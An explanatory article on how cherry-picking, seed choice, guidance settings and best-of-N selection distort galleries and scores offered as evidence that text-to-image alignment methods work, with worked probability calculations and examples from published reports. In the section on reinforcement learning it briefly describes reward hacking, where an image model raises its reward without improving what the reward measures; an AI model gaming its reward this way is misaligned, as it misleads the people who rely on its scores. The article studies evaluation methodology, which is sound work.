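# Cherry-picking and sample selection in judging whether image model alignment works

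## How image models are aligned, and how images become evidence

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Afterwards they usually change the model, or the software around it, so that its pictures follow the prompt more closely, appeal more to people, or do less harm. Any such change is an alignment method, and the model before the change is the base model. Researchers and companies nearly always use pictures as part of their evidence that an alignment method works, often showing the new model's pictures beside the base model's. The strength of that evidence depends on how they generated and selected the pictures.

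### From noise to image

Most image models whose workings are public are diffusion models or flow models. The two are close relatives: both start from random noise and turn it into an image over a number of small steps. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, set out the flow version, which is the easier one to follow. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and a field of random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

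$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean image, and at $t=1$ it is nothing but noise. The straight line from image to noise has the direction $\epsilon - x_0$, and a neural network learns to predict this direction from the mixture, the value of $t$ and the caption. To make a new picture, the software draws fresh noise, starts at $t=1$ and goes the other way. It computes the predicted direction, moves the noisy image a short distance against it, and repeats until $t$ reaches 0. Forty steps is a typical number. The prompt acts at every step, since the prediction depends on it. The early steps settle the coarse layout and the later ones fill in detail. (In most current models all this happens in a compressed code for the image, and a separate decoder turns the finished code into pixels.)

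The noise comes from a random number generator, which gives the same sequence of numbers every time it starts from the same value, called the seed. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of seeds, traces their influence to the initial noise and any further noise that the software adds during generation. The researchers generated images in 40 steps, switched from one seed to another partway through, and saw no visible change, so they concluded that the initial noise accounts for nearly all of the seed's effect. Their test used DDIM, a sampling procedure that in its usual setting adds no further noise, so it is weak evidence about procedures that do. They also found that the position and size of an object depend largely on the seed and hardly on the adjectives in the prompt, and that some seeds give better images on average than others.

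The seed, prompt, model, number of steps and other settings together determine an image. When all of these stay the same, the image can be reproduced exactly. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) regenerated 128 images on another graphics card of the same type, and every pixel matched. Keeping the seed and changing the model is also useful, because both models then start from the same noise. This removes one source of luck from the comparison, although a single pair still covers only one starting point.

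One of the other settings, the guidance scale, needs its own explanation. Without it, images often follow the prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual cure. During training the software leaves out the caption at random, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the software then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

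$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $\epsilon(z,c)$ is the prediction for the noisy image $z$ with the prompt $c$, $\epsilon(z)$ is the prediction without a prompt, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. (This network predicts the noise rather than the direction, but the formula works for either.) At $w=0$ guidance has no effect. Many programs report $1+w$ as the guidance scale, so a scale of 1 means no guidance. A higher scale tends to give cleaner images that fit the prompt better, but it also makes the images for one prompt more alike. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) also describes this trade-off between quality and diversity. Guidance can therefore produce, without any training, the kind of improvement that alignment methods aim for. If an aligned model and its base model run at different guidance scales, a difference between their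 images could come from the alignment or from the guidance.

For each prompt, a model has a distribution of possible images, some likelier than others, and each seed draws one of them. In an invented example, the prompt "a brown dog to the left of a red umbrella" is run with seeds 0 to 3. Seed 0 gives exactly that, seed 1 puts the dog under the umbrella, seed 2 makes the umbrella brown, and seed 3 puts the dog on the right. How well the model handles this prompt is the share of all seeds that give a correct image, and four images give only a rough estimate of that share. If the share is one in four, a fresh set of four seeds will contain no correct image 32% of the time, exactly one 42% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. Two people who each tested the same model honestly with four seeds could easily disagree about whether it can do the task. A typical image-generation interface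 also offers four images for a prompt, according to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*.

OpenAI declined to say whether its ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method (which builds an image piece by piece) or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Seeds and guidance may work differently in an autoregressive or hybrid system. But autoregressive models normally make random choices too, so a single prompt still produces a distribution of possible images.

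### Three meanings of alignment

"Alignment" refers to three different aims in this field, and writers do not always say which one they mean. Xu and colleagues call a score for following the prompt an "alignment reward", while *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses the word for fitting a model to human preferences.

An image follows its prompt if it contains what the text asked for, even if it is ugly. Xu and colleagues rank having the right objects in the right number as the most important requirement, followed by attributes such as colour and material, then spatial relations, then actions and poses. Viewers can check most of this as a matter of fact, but some cases are unclear. For example, Bhatnagar's labellers needed a written rule for when a cut watermelon counts as pink.

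Human preference means which of several pictures people would rather have. It depends on lighting, composition, texture and, for portraits, the attractiveness of the face. It overlaps with following the prompt, because people may reject a picture that ignores the request. When Xu and colleagues' annotators compare two images, they look first at consistency with the text, then at distorted shapes, then at texture, and last at aesthetic appeal. Images from strong models usually pass the first two checks, so the annotators choose by texture and appeal. A claim about preference describes a particular group of people, and another group might choose differently.

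The third aim is to avoid harmful or stereotyped output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and self-harm, among other categories. This aim can conflict with the first, because a model should not follow some prompts. One picture is enough to show that a model can produce gore, but judging whether it stereotypes requires many. If the prompt is "a doctor" and the picture shows a man, nothing is wrong with that picture, and any fault appears only when nearly all the doctors are men across many seeds.

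### Kinds of alignment method

Preference tuning starts from pairs of images for the same prompt, in which people have marked the one they prefer. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs without first building a separate model to score images. For a prompt $y$, a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w|y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_w|y)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l|y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_l|y)}\right)$$

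where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an image under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move from the old one. The expression falls when the preferred image gains more probability, relative to the base model, than the rejected one does. The probability of a whole image is hard to compute for a diffusion model, so in practice training substitutes a measure of how well the model removes noise from each of the two images.

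In reinforcement learning, the model draws a group of images for a prompt, an automatic check gives each a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring images more likely. One such method, Flow-GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If an object detector scored the four dog pictures 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct picture would count for about +1.7 and each of the others for about −0.6. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the general form, in which training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the base model. The reward may come from a network that predicts human preferences, from a detector, or from a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture.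 Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) sort rewards this way in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, and also mention earlier work that used a statistical parity reward to promote diversity and fairness. All of these rewards only approximate what people want, so a model can learn to raise its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking.

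Concept removal tries to make a model unable to draw something, such as nudity or the style of a living artist. A common method applies guidance in reverse. Developers compare the base model's predictions with and without the concept's name, use the difference to set a target that points away from the concept, and train the model until its ordinary prediction for that name matches the target. The change is in the model itself, so people who download it cannot simply switch the change off. Images that lack the concept are weak evidence that it is gone, since a different prompt or seed may bring it back. Developers can also intervene before training. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to reduce harmful and sensitive material in the training data.

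System-level methods change a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt enhancer, a language model that rewrites a short request into a detailed one before the image model receives it. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also develops a basic prompt, using web search if needed, and can make several images from it. For safety, OpenAI refuses some requests before generation, blocks some input images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In another method, best-of-N, the system generates N images for one prompt and keeps the one chosen by a picker. The picker may be a person or a program, including the reward models used in reinforcement learning. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*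 (2026) lists other methods that need no training, including one that adjusts the starting noise. A picture from a commercial product may therefore depend on a model, a rewriter, several filters and perhaps a picker, and anyone who gives the same prompt to the model alone should expect a different result.

### Pictures and scores as evidence

Evidence that an alignment method works can be qualitative or quantitative. Qualitative evidence consists of images for the reader to look at, usually in a gallery, a set of images that shows what a model does. Quantitative evidence consists of scores. A judge, again a person or a program, decides whether each of many images is correct, or which of two is better, and the researchers report the totals. The images usually come from a prompt set, a published list of prompts on which researchers compare models. The same program can serve as a picker, which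 selects the image to keep, or as a judge, which assesses the image that was kept. In Bhatnagar's main comparisons, no picker that could run in practice is also a judge, because a program that chose an image for its high score will tend to pass it as well.

Both forms of evidence need a baseline, which is whatever the researchers compare the aligned model with. The natural baseline for measuring the effect of an alignment method is the base model under the same settings. A company may care more about whether its new product beats its previous one or a rival's. OpenAI, for example, compares ChatGPT Images 2.5 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two, so readers cannot attribute differences in the results to any one method.

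The May 2026 report on Qwen-Image-2.0 is a fair example of how technical reports now use the two forms. Three pages of images before the introduction show the model's range. Later, the Qwen Team support their claim that reinforcement learning improved texture and realism with a page of before-and-after pictures, but give no score for that step. They then show rows of pictures from as many as six models for the same prompt, and point out each rival's misspelt characters and misplaced objects. They judge the model's overall standing by LMArena, a website where users compare images without knowing which model made them.

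Developers can also use sample images to decide how to build a model. Xu and colleagues trained two reward models for aesthetic quality, one on pairs of images and one on images rated individually from 1 to 5. They used both for reinforcement learning and printed the resulting images for three prompts. Based on that comparison, they adopted individual ratings for the final system. The caption doesn't give the seeds or say how they chose the prompts. For the final model, they report scores on a prompt set and in an LMArena-style arena.

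Only pictures can reveal a fault that nobody thought to score, or let readers apply their own taste. Hong and colleagues looked through their trained models' output for defects that the rewards had missed, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. Scores can cover hundreds of prompts and many seeds, so they can describe the distribution of a model's outputs with a margin of error. Claims about safety are mostly claims about rates, so they rely especially heavily on scores. For example, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to provoke violations, ran them through the whole system, and counted how often an unsafe image would have reached the user.

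## What cherry-picking is, and what a chosen image can prove

A model can generate far more images than anyone could print, so every gallery involves a choice. A gallery is cherry-picked when that choice depends on how the images turned out and readers don't know enough to correct for it. If an author settles on seeds 0 to 7 in advance and prints whatever comes out, the choice doesn't bias the gallery in the model's favor, because it was made before the results were known.

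To correct for selection, a reader mainly needs to know how many candidates there were and what rule the picker followed. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) captioned a page of pictures from their Parti model "Selected Parti images". Readers can tell from this that the pictures were selected, but not whether each was chosen from two candidates or two hundred.

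This definition doesn't depend on intent. A researcher who deletes dull pictures out of habit can mislead readers as badly as one who means to. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a study of how generative AI produces false positives in science, argues that researchers usually don't measure how often a convincing result would appear even if the claimed effect were absent. It attributes this mostly to convention and reporting formats rather than misconduct.

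In *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023) report that the specialists in their study generally assumed that authors publish their best images. The study was small and covered a single technology company. But if the assumption is common, it hurts careful authors too, because readers will discount a random gallery as heavily as a cherry-picked one unless the author explains how they selected the images.

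### Hard cases

OpenAI's launch post *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) labels many of its pictures with the number of images each was chosen from. A whiteboard covered in handwriting is marked "Best of 8", a grid of sixteen specified objects "Best of 5", and a cat in a detective hat "Best of 1". The choice depended on the outcome, but the labels let a reader allow for most of that, so this is selection and hardly cherry-picking.

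Readers cannot fully account for the selection, because OpenAI does not say who picked the images, by what rule, or how many prompts it tried and dropped. If staff had tried forty prompts with eight images each and published only the best few, they would have chosen from 320 images. Each label also covers only one step. In a sequence that turns the cat into a video-game character, the labels are 1, 1, 2 and 8, and each picture builds on the one before. A user who accepts the first result at every step is therefore less likely to reach the end of the sequence than any single label suggests.

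Picking an image by eye as typical is a mild form of cherry-picking. The author is not looking for the best image, but still chooses after seeing the results, and readers cannot check the judgement. A typical image also hides how often the model fails, because it will be a correct one whether the model gets the prompt right 55% or 95% of the time.

Authors may not know what is typical either. One specialist interviewed by Assogba and colleagues looked at about 64 images per round of evaluation and never more than 100. The researchers then let people browse tens of thousands of images with a tool called Ravel. One participant, whose team had trained the face model on display, discovered that the model could not draw people in a kind of fuzzy winter hat that was fairly common in the training data.

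A gallery of failures is selected by outcome, just like a gallery of successes. This is fine if the author claims only that these faults occur. It becomes cherry-picking when the author uses the gallery to suggest that the model is bad. A model that fails on only 1% of its images still produces about ten failures per thousand, enough to fill a page and make the model look bad.

Discarding broken renders can bias a sample, because whether a render breaks often depends on its content. The loss is harmless when the cause has nothing to do with what the images show, as when a power cut spoils a batch. Assogba and colleagues ran PULSE, a program that turns a tiny, blurred portrait into a sharp one, on 30,000 celebrity photographs. It gave no output for 7,908 of them, about 26%, even though they had doubled its number of search steps. Failures were concentrated among photographs with hats, sunglasses,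 heavy face paint, or a hand or microphone in front of the face, so a gallery of only the successful outputs would not show how often PULSE fails on such photographs.

If the author reports how many images are missing, readers can work out the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose a hypothetical 80% of PULSE's remaining pictures were good. The success rate for the whole set would be 59% if every missing picture were a failure and 85% if every one were a success.

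Some products draw several images for each request and use a picker to choose the one the user sees. Because the picker is part of the product, a picture from a single request is a fair sample of the product, but not of the model inside it. Bhatnagar compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a public image model, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, on 398 prompts. One random image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts. When a program picked one of 16 images, the figure rose to 58.8%, with no change to the model. The same picker raised the trained model from 68.0% to 77.8%. A company that tested its new model with a picker and its old one without would attribute the picker's gain to the training. If staff make ten requests to the product and publish the best result without saying so, they are cherry-picking.

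### Can, usually and never

Authors use galleries to support claims that a model can do something, that it usually does it, or that it never does it. The same chosen image supports each of these claims to a different degree.

One genuine image proves that a model can do something, however many failures came before it. If all sixteen objects in OpenAI's grid are right, then GPT-4o can draw such a grid. But this is a weak claim, because two models may differ much less in what they can do than in what they usually do. In Bhatnagar's study, one random image was 1.65 times as likely to be correct from the trained model as from the base model. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model produced a correct image for 382 of the 398 prompts and the base model for 365, a ratio of only 1.05. An author who made that many tries could show a correct image from either model for more than nine in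 ten prompts.

Claims about stereotypes have the same problem. If a model draws 95% of doctors as men, someone who generates 80 doctors can expect about four women among them, and can publish a balanced row of eight. The row proves that the model can draw a woman as a doctor, but the complaint was about how often it does, which a chosen row can't show.

The claim that alignment gave a model a new ability implies both that the aligned model can succeed at a task and that the base model never does. No picture from the aligned model is evidence about whether the base model ever succeeds.

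Most claims for alignment methods are that the aligned model follows prompts more often or that people prefer its pictures more often. Selection distorts the evidence for these claims the most, and the size of the distortion can be calculated.

### What selection does to the evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa measure evidence by the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}$$

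Here $T$ means that the claim is true, $\neg T$ that it is false, and $C$ that the result looks convincing. Readers multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by $\Lambda$. If the result would look convincing equally often whether the claim is true or false, $\Lambda$ is 1 and readers should keep their original odds.

Suppose that a method that works gives a correct image 60% of the time, while a useless one leaves the model at 40%. One success, on a seed the author fixed in advance, favours "it works" by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Now suppose that the author instead generates $m$ images and publishes a success if there is one. With a success rate of $p$, the chance of having something to publish is

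$$1-(1-p)^m$$

This has the same form as Kamitani and Shirakawa's expression for how selection affects the denominator of the ratio. Here, picking also raises the numerator. As $m$ grows, the numerator and denominator both approach 1, and so does their ratio.

| Images generated | Chance of a success if the method works | Chance of a success if it is useless | Evidence for "it works" |
|---|---|---|---|
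| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 1.31 to 1 |
| 4 | 97.4% | 87.0% | 1.12 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.4% | 1.006 to 1 |

A reader who starts at even odds should put the chance that the method works at 60% after seeing the random success and at 50.1% after seeing the success chosen from ten.

More chosen pictures add little evidence. If a gallery shows one success for each of twelve prompts, and the images are random and independent, together they favour the method by about 130 to 1. If each was chosen as a success from ten tries, they favour it by only 1.07 to 1. Twelve random images with seven successes and five failures are stronger evidence, at 2.25 to 1, because each failure cancels one success, leaving two. A flawless gallery ought to make readers suspicious, because even the working method would produce twelve random successes in a row only about once in 460 attempts.

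Cherry-picking also keeps the most informative result from being published. If all ten tries fail, the evidence is about 58 to 1 against the method, but the author has no successful image to show.

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that readers shown a successful image chosen from $m$ learn only that at least one of the $m$ succeeded, so the probability of that event belongs in the ratio. They are replying to the objection that a picture is the same however the author found it, so the discarded ones cannot affect its value. The objection relies on the likelihood principle, which holds that once the observation is fixed, only its probability under each hypothesis matters. Their reply is that the objection mistakes the observation for the success of one particular image named in advance. This seems right. If the author printed all ten images, readers would have ten results to weigh and the problem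 would disappear.

A chosen image is still some evidence when lucky successes are rare. *Phantom Evidence* uses a running example in which a convincing result appears 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false, so a single result favours the claim by 45 to 1. If the result is chosen from twenty independent tries, a convincing one appears 33% of the time even when the claim is false, and the evidence drops to 2.7 to 1. After about 35 tries, a false claim is more likely than not to have a convincing result. How much choosing weakens the evidence therefore depends on both the number of tries and how often luck alone produces a success. Ten tries are far too many when a useless method succeeds 40% of the time.

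In practice nobody knows $m$ exactly. An author may have reworded the prompt, changed the guidance scale or gone back to an earlier version of the model, and each of these was another chance to get a good image by luck. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that there is no unique count. They ask researchers to record what they ran and describe the selection rule, and would treat any number as a lower bound.

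### How many clean images a "never" claim needs

Many safety claims take the form "the model no longer draws this", and the evidence for them is a set of images without a failure. If the model fails at a rate $f$, the chance that $n$ random, independent images are all clean is $(1-f)^n$. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate remains compatible with the clean images as long as this chance is at least 5%. The highest compatible rate is therefore

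$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the approximation holds for large $n$. Sixteen clean images leave room for a failure rate of up to 17%. Four leave room for 53%. It takes 299 to get below 1%, and about 30,000 to get down to one in ten thousand.

Even these bounds are a little generous, because they assume that the judge notices every failure. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, sixteen images that pass are compatible with a failure rate as high as 21%. The bounds also apply only to the kind of prompt that produced the images, so clean results on polite requests do not bound the failure rate when users try to provoke failures.

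Chosen clean images put no bound on how often a model fails, because an author who discards the failures can always collect sixteen clean pictures. This takes 32 tries on average if the model fails half the time, and 160 if it fails nine times in ten. Readers can't rule out either failure rate from the gallery, since it would look clean in both cases.

Bhatnagar's results show why the absence of a correct image in many tries doesn't prove that a model can never produce one. For 20 prompts, the trained model had produced a correct image and the base model had not, in 128 tries each. By the formula, no success in 128 tries still allows a success rate of up to 2.3%. The true limit is somewhat higher here, because these prompts were picked out of 398 for having no base-model success. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries per prompt, and it produced a correct image for 10 of the 20. For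 those ten, reinforcement learning had made a rare success frequent rather than created a new ability. For the other ten, which include "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", a success rate of up to about 0.3% remains possible. The rate could be higher if the automatic judges missed correct images, since people checked only the images that the judges had passed.

### The gallery argument, step by step

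When authors offer a gallery as support for an alignment method, they usually leave the argument unstated. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. These images came from the method.
2. They are better than the baseline's images.
3. They are typical of what the two models produce.
4. So the method works.

The images shown normally did come from the method, but a prompt rewriter, a higher guidance scale or a picker can also improve a picture, and much of its quality may come from the base model. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe an extreme case from neuroscience, where researchers try to reconstruct what a person saw from recordings of brain activity, using a diffusion model to draw the result. The diffusion model makes nearly everything look realistic, even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. In their illustrative figures, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones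 look real, so a genuine reconstruction is only 1.06 times as likely to look real as a spurious one. A harder test is whether the reconstruction can identify the true picture among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, a genuine one is 90 times as likely to pass. An attractive gallery from an aligned model is often weak evidence that the alignment worked, because the base model's pictures were already attractive.

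Readers can judge whether the printed images look better than the baseline's, but they cannot see whether the baseline had the same settings and as many tries. An author who chooses the pairs can usually find some that favour either side. Sometimes the effect disappears when the baseline is fair. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a reanalysis of one brain-reconstruction study that they carried out with others. They found that the original researchers had selectively reported their best examples, and that the study's main innovations had no discernible advantage under a fair comparison.

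The argument depends most on the images being typical, which is also what a gallery is least able to show, because whether an image is typical depends on the images left out and on the prompts. In Bhatnagar's tests, a single image from the base model was correct 99.5% of the time for prompts with one everyday object, and 9.9% of the time for prompts such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". An author could present images from either set of prompts as typical of the model.

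A single category can mislead, as Assogba and colleagues saw when they asked five people to compare two versions of BigGAN, an older generator that draws named classes of object. All five judged one version, BigGAN-deep, to be more diverse on sea urchins. But when they searched across all the classes for mode collapse, where a model keeps drawing nearly the same image, they found it was more common in BigGAN-deep.

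Even a random gallery can carry less evidence than its size suggests, because images that share a weakness tend to fail together. If every pair of results has the correlation $\varrho$, Kamitani and Shirakawa show that $n$ results are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varrho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, sixteen images count as 6.4, and no number of images can count as more than ten.

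Even if the images are typical and better, they don't prove that the method works, because a gallery can miss what the method made worse. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review of ways to evaluate an earlier family of image generators, warns that judging by samples can favour models that overfit, meaning that they stay too close to their training images. Judging by samples also doesn't reveal whether a model has stopped drawing some kinds of image. Looking for the nearest training image is a poor test for overfitting, since a model that stores slightly altered copies can pass it.

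Reinforcement learning can make a model's images less varied. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 images for one prompt amounted to 4.3 clearly different images from the base model and 3.1 from the trained model. Readers can't see this difference in a gallery with one image per prompt.

### The defence that galleries only illustrate

Authors can reply that their evidence is in the tables and that the gallery only shows readers what the numbers mean. That is a good answer where it is true. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend much the same division. They say galleries belong in the part of a paper that describes what the researchers obtained, and the part that readers weigh as evidence should contain only tests that a plausible fake would fail.

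A reader can check the defence by removing the pictures and seeing whether every claim still has support. The Qwen Team's claim about texture and realism fails this check because it rested only on before-and-after pictures.

Pictures probably also influence readers more than the defence implies. Assogba and colleagues call visually impressive samples "paramount" for publishing in the field. All four specialists in their first round of interviews were dissatisfied with the standard score of the time, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Each had seen cases where the score did not match human judgement. Readers who distrust the scores are likely to rely on the pictures instead.

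An illustration should at least agree with its table. If the table gives 60% for the aligned model and 40% for the base model, ten random images from each would contain about six successes for the aligned model and four for the base model. A row of ten successes above a row of ten failures does not match those rates. An author who still wants to show particular pictures can say in the caption how many candidates there were and who chose. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that authors should disclose selection whether or not it made a difference. If it made none, the author loses almost nothing by disclosing it, and if it did, hiding it misleads the reader. They admit that an author who reports the number of tries may fare worse in peer review than a competitor who doesn't, and they want journals to stop penalizing authors for disclosure.

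## Choosing the best of many images

Best-of-N generates N images for a prompt and keeps only the picker's favourite. This doesn't change the model, but the chosen images can look as if a better model made them. How much better they look depends on N, how much the images for each prompt differ, and how well the picker tells good images from bad ones.

### How much selection buys

If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct image among $N$ independent ones is $1-(1-p)^N$. A model that succeeds 20% of the time therefore has a success in 59% of sets of four and in 97% of sets of 16. To be 95% sure of a success, an author needs 14 images at a success rate of 20%, 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%. Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so even 299 images would take only about nine minutes.

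The formula holds for one prompt. Over a whole set of prompts, selection usually helps less than the formula predicts from the average success rate, because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's success rate averages 20% over 100 prompts. If it succeeds 20% of the time on each prompt, best-of-16 with a perfect picker gets about 97 right. If it always succeeds on 20 prompts and never on the other 80, best-of-16 gets 20 right, no more than with one image per prompt. Real prompt sets fall between these two cases.

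Beauty and realism come in degrees, so they need a different calculation. Suppose that the quality of a model's images for one prompt follows a normal distribution. The chance that all $N$ images fall below a level $x$ is $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. With $\varphi$ for the bell curve itself, the best image lies on average

$$m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

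standard deviations above the mean.

| Images per prompt (N) | Chance of at least one success, if one image succeeds 20% of the time | Average height of the best image above the mean (standard deviations) | Chance that the best image beats one random image from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 59% | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 97% | 1.77 | 94% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 2.51 | 99% |
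| 512 | nearly 100% | 3.04 | 99.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 images. Generating 512 instead takes 32 times as much compute and adds another 1.3 standard deviations.

The last column doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If we pool the $N$ candidates with one more image from the same model, each of the $N+1$ images is equally likely to be the best, so the added image wins one time in $N+1$. The best of 16 images therefore beats a single unselected image from the same model 94% of the time, and the best of four wins 80% of the time. To win 80% of comparisons between single unselected images, an alignment method would have to raise quality by about 1.2 standard deviations, assuming the spread stays the same.

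These figures assume a perfect picker. If the picker's score has a correlation of $r$ with true quality, and both follow normal distributions, the average gain shrinks to $r\,m_N$. With a correlation of 0.5, picking from 16 images raises quality by an average of 0.88 standard deviations, about what a perfect picker gains from three images.

### Selecting for one model or for both

Using a picker on only one side of a comparison can inflate an aligned model's lead, and Bhatnagar's figures show by how much. Each row below gives the share of prompts with a correct image. All rows that involve picking use the same picker.

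| Aligned model | Base model | Lead of the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16: 77.8% | One image: 41.2% | 36.6 points |
| One image: 68.0% | One image: 41.2% | 26.8 points |
| Best of 16: 77.8% | Best of 16: 58.8% | 19.0 points |
| One image: 68.0% | Best of 16: 58.8% | 9.3 points |

(Bhatnagar subtracts before rounding, so some differences here and below are off by 0.1.)

The lead of 36.6 points overstates the effect of alignment because it includes the gain from using a picker. The other rows are valid comparisons that measure different things. Comparing one image with one image measures how training changed an ordinary output. Comparing 16 with 16 measures the difference between two products that both use a picker. Comparing one aligned image with the best of 16 base images tests whether picking could have replaced the training.

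Showing the best of the same number of images from each model is fair, but it can still change the apparent size of an effect. Suppose two models succeed on 20% and 40% of single images for a prompt. If a perfect picker chooses from 16 images per model, the success rates rise to 97.2% and 99.97%, and the large difference nearly disappears. Selection has the opposite effect on win rates. A model that is half a standard deviation better wins 64% of comparisons between single images, but about three in four when both models show their best of 16, because the best images of each model vary less.

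Choosing the best of many images also favors models whose images vary more in quality. Suppose alignment raises average quality by 0.5 standard deviations but reduces the spread in quality among images for the same prompt by 20%. With one image from each model, the aligned model leads by 0.5 standard deviations on average. Its lead falls to 0.15 with the best of 16 and disappears with the best of 100. With more images than that, the base model leads.

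Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found such reversals in real models. They generated 128 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with several versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, including the public Flow-GRPO version that Bhatnagar also used. On GenEval2, a set of 800 demanding prompts, the Flow-GRPO version scored 0.235 with one image and the base model scored 0.180, a relative lead of 30%. With the best of 16 images, the lead shrank to 0.507 against 0.498. With the best of 128, the Flow-GRPO version trailed the base model by 3%, at 0.666 against 0.685.

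They explain this by comparing the two models level by level. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the aligned model's lead at the point below which a share $u$ of each model's images falls, averaged over prompts. The lead at best-of-N is then

$$A_N=\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

All levels count equally at $N=1$, but at $N=16$ the best tenth of the images carries 81% of the weight. Training can improve the typical image while making excellent ones rarer, and this is easier to see when $N$ is large.

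The reversal didn't happen everywhere. On prompts that ask for written text, the trained models stayed ahead, but their lead shrank as $N$ grew. Their lead on human preference, as predicted by a scoring model not used in the training, hardly changed. Wang and Ying picked each image with the same score they reported, so some of the winners at $N=128$ probably scored higher than they deserved.

### Reranking in published results

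OpenAI's first DALL-E generated 512 images for each caption. According to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper that introduced it, a separate model scored how well each image matched the caption, and the researchers used the top-ranked images for both the pictures and the measurements unless they stated otherwise. This is called reranking.

In a human evaluation, five people compared a DALL-E image, picked from 512, with one from DF-GAN, an earlier generator. The majority found DALL-E's image the better match for the caption 93.3% of the time and the more realistic one 90.0% of the time. The description of the comparison mentions no reranking for DF-GAN. These win rates don't show how good a single unselected DALL-E image was, because the best of 512 images, chosen by a perfect picker, would beat a random one from the same model 99.8% of the time. The actual picker was far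 from perfect, but it scored how well each image matched the caption, which the voters also judged.

The paper reports the number of candidates and shows how the results change with it. Two automatic scores improved as the number rose to 32 and improved more slowly after that. By the arithmetic above, choosing the best of 32 gains about two standard deviations, and going from 32 to 512 adds about one more.

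Yu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt in the experiments with their Parti model, which they contrast with DALL-E's 512. Here too, a model ranked the images by how well they matched the text. The "selected" pictures in their gallery were therefore probably chosen twice, first by a model from 16 images and then by a person from the highest-ranked images.

Selection can reverse the order of two models. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) uses a picker called VQAScore, which rates how well an image fits its prompt. SD-XL follows prompts less well than DALL-E 3, but the paper shows cases where the best of three SD-XL images beats DALL-E 3's image. These are chosen cases, so they show only that a reversal can happen, though three images is fewer than many interfaces offer by default. With nine candidates and difficult prompts, the picker raised DALL-E 3's score by 0.30 and SD-XL's by 0.27, two to three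 times the improvement from the next-best picker.

*AtelierEval* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well people and language models write prompts. Each prompt produces four images on each of four image models. An automatic judge scores them all, and only the highest-scored image counts. The stated reason is that real users retry a few times. Every prompt writer gets the same four tries, so the comparison between them is fair. But the absolute scores describe only the best of four images, and the same judge both picks the image and grades it, so any mistake that raises an image's score also makes that image more likely to count.

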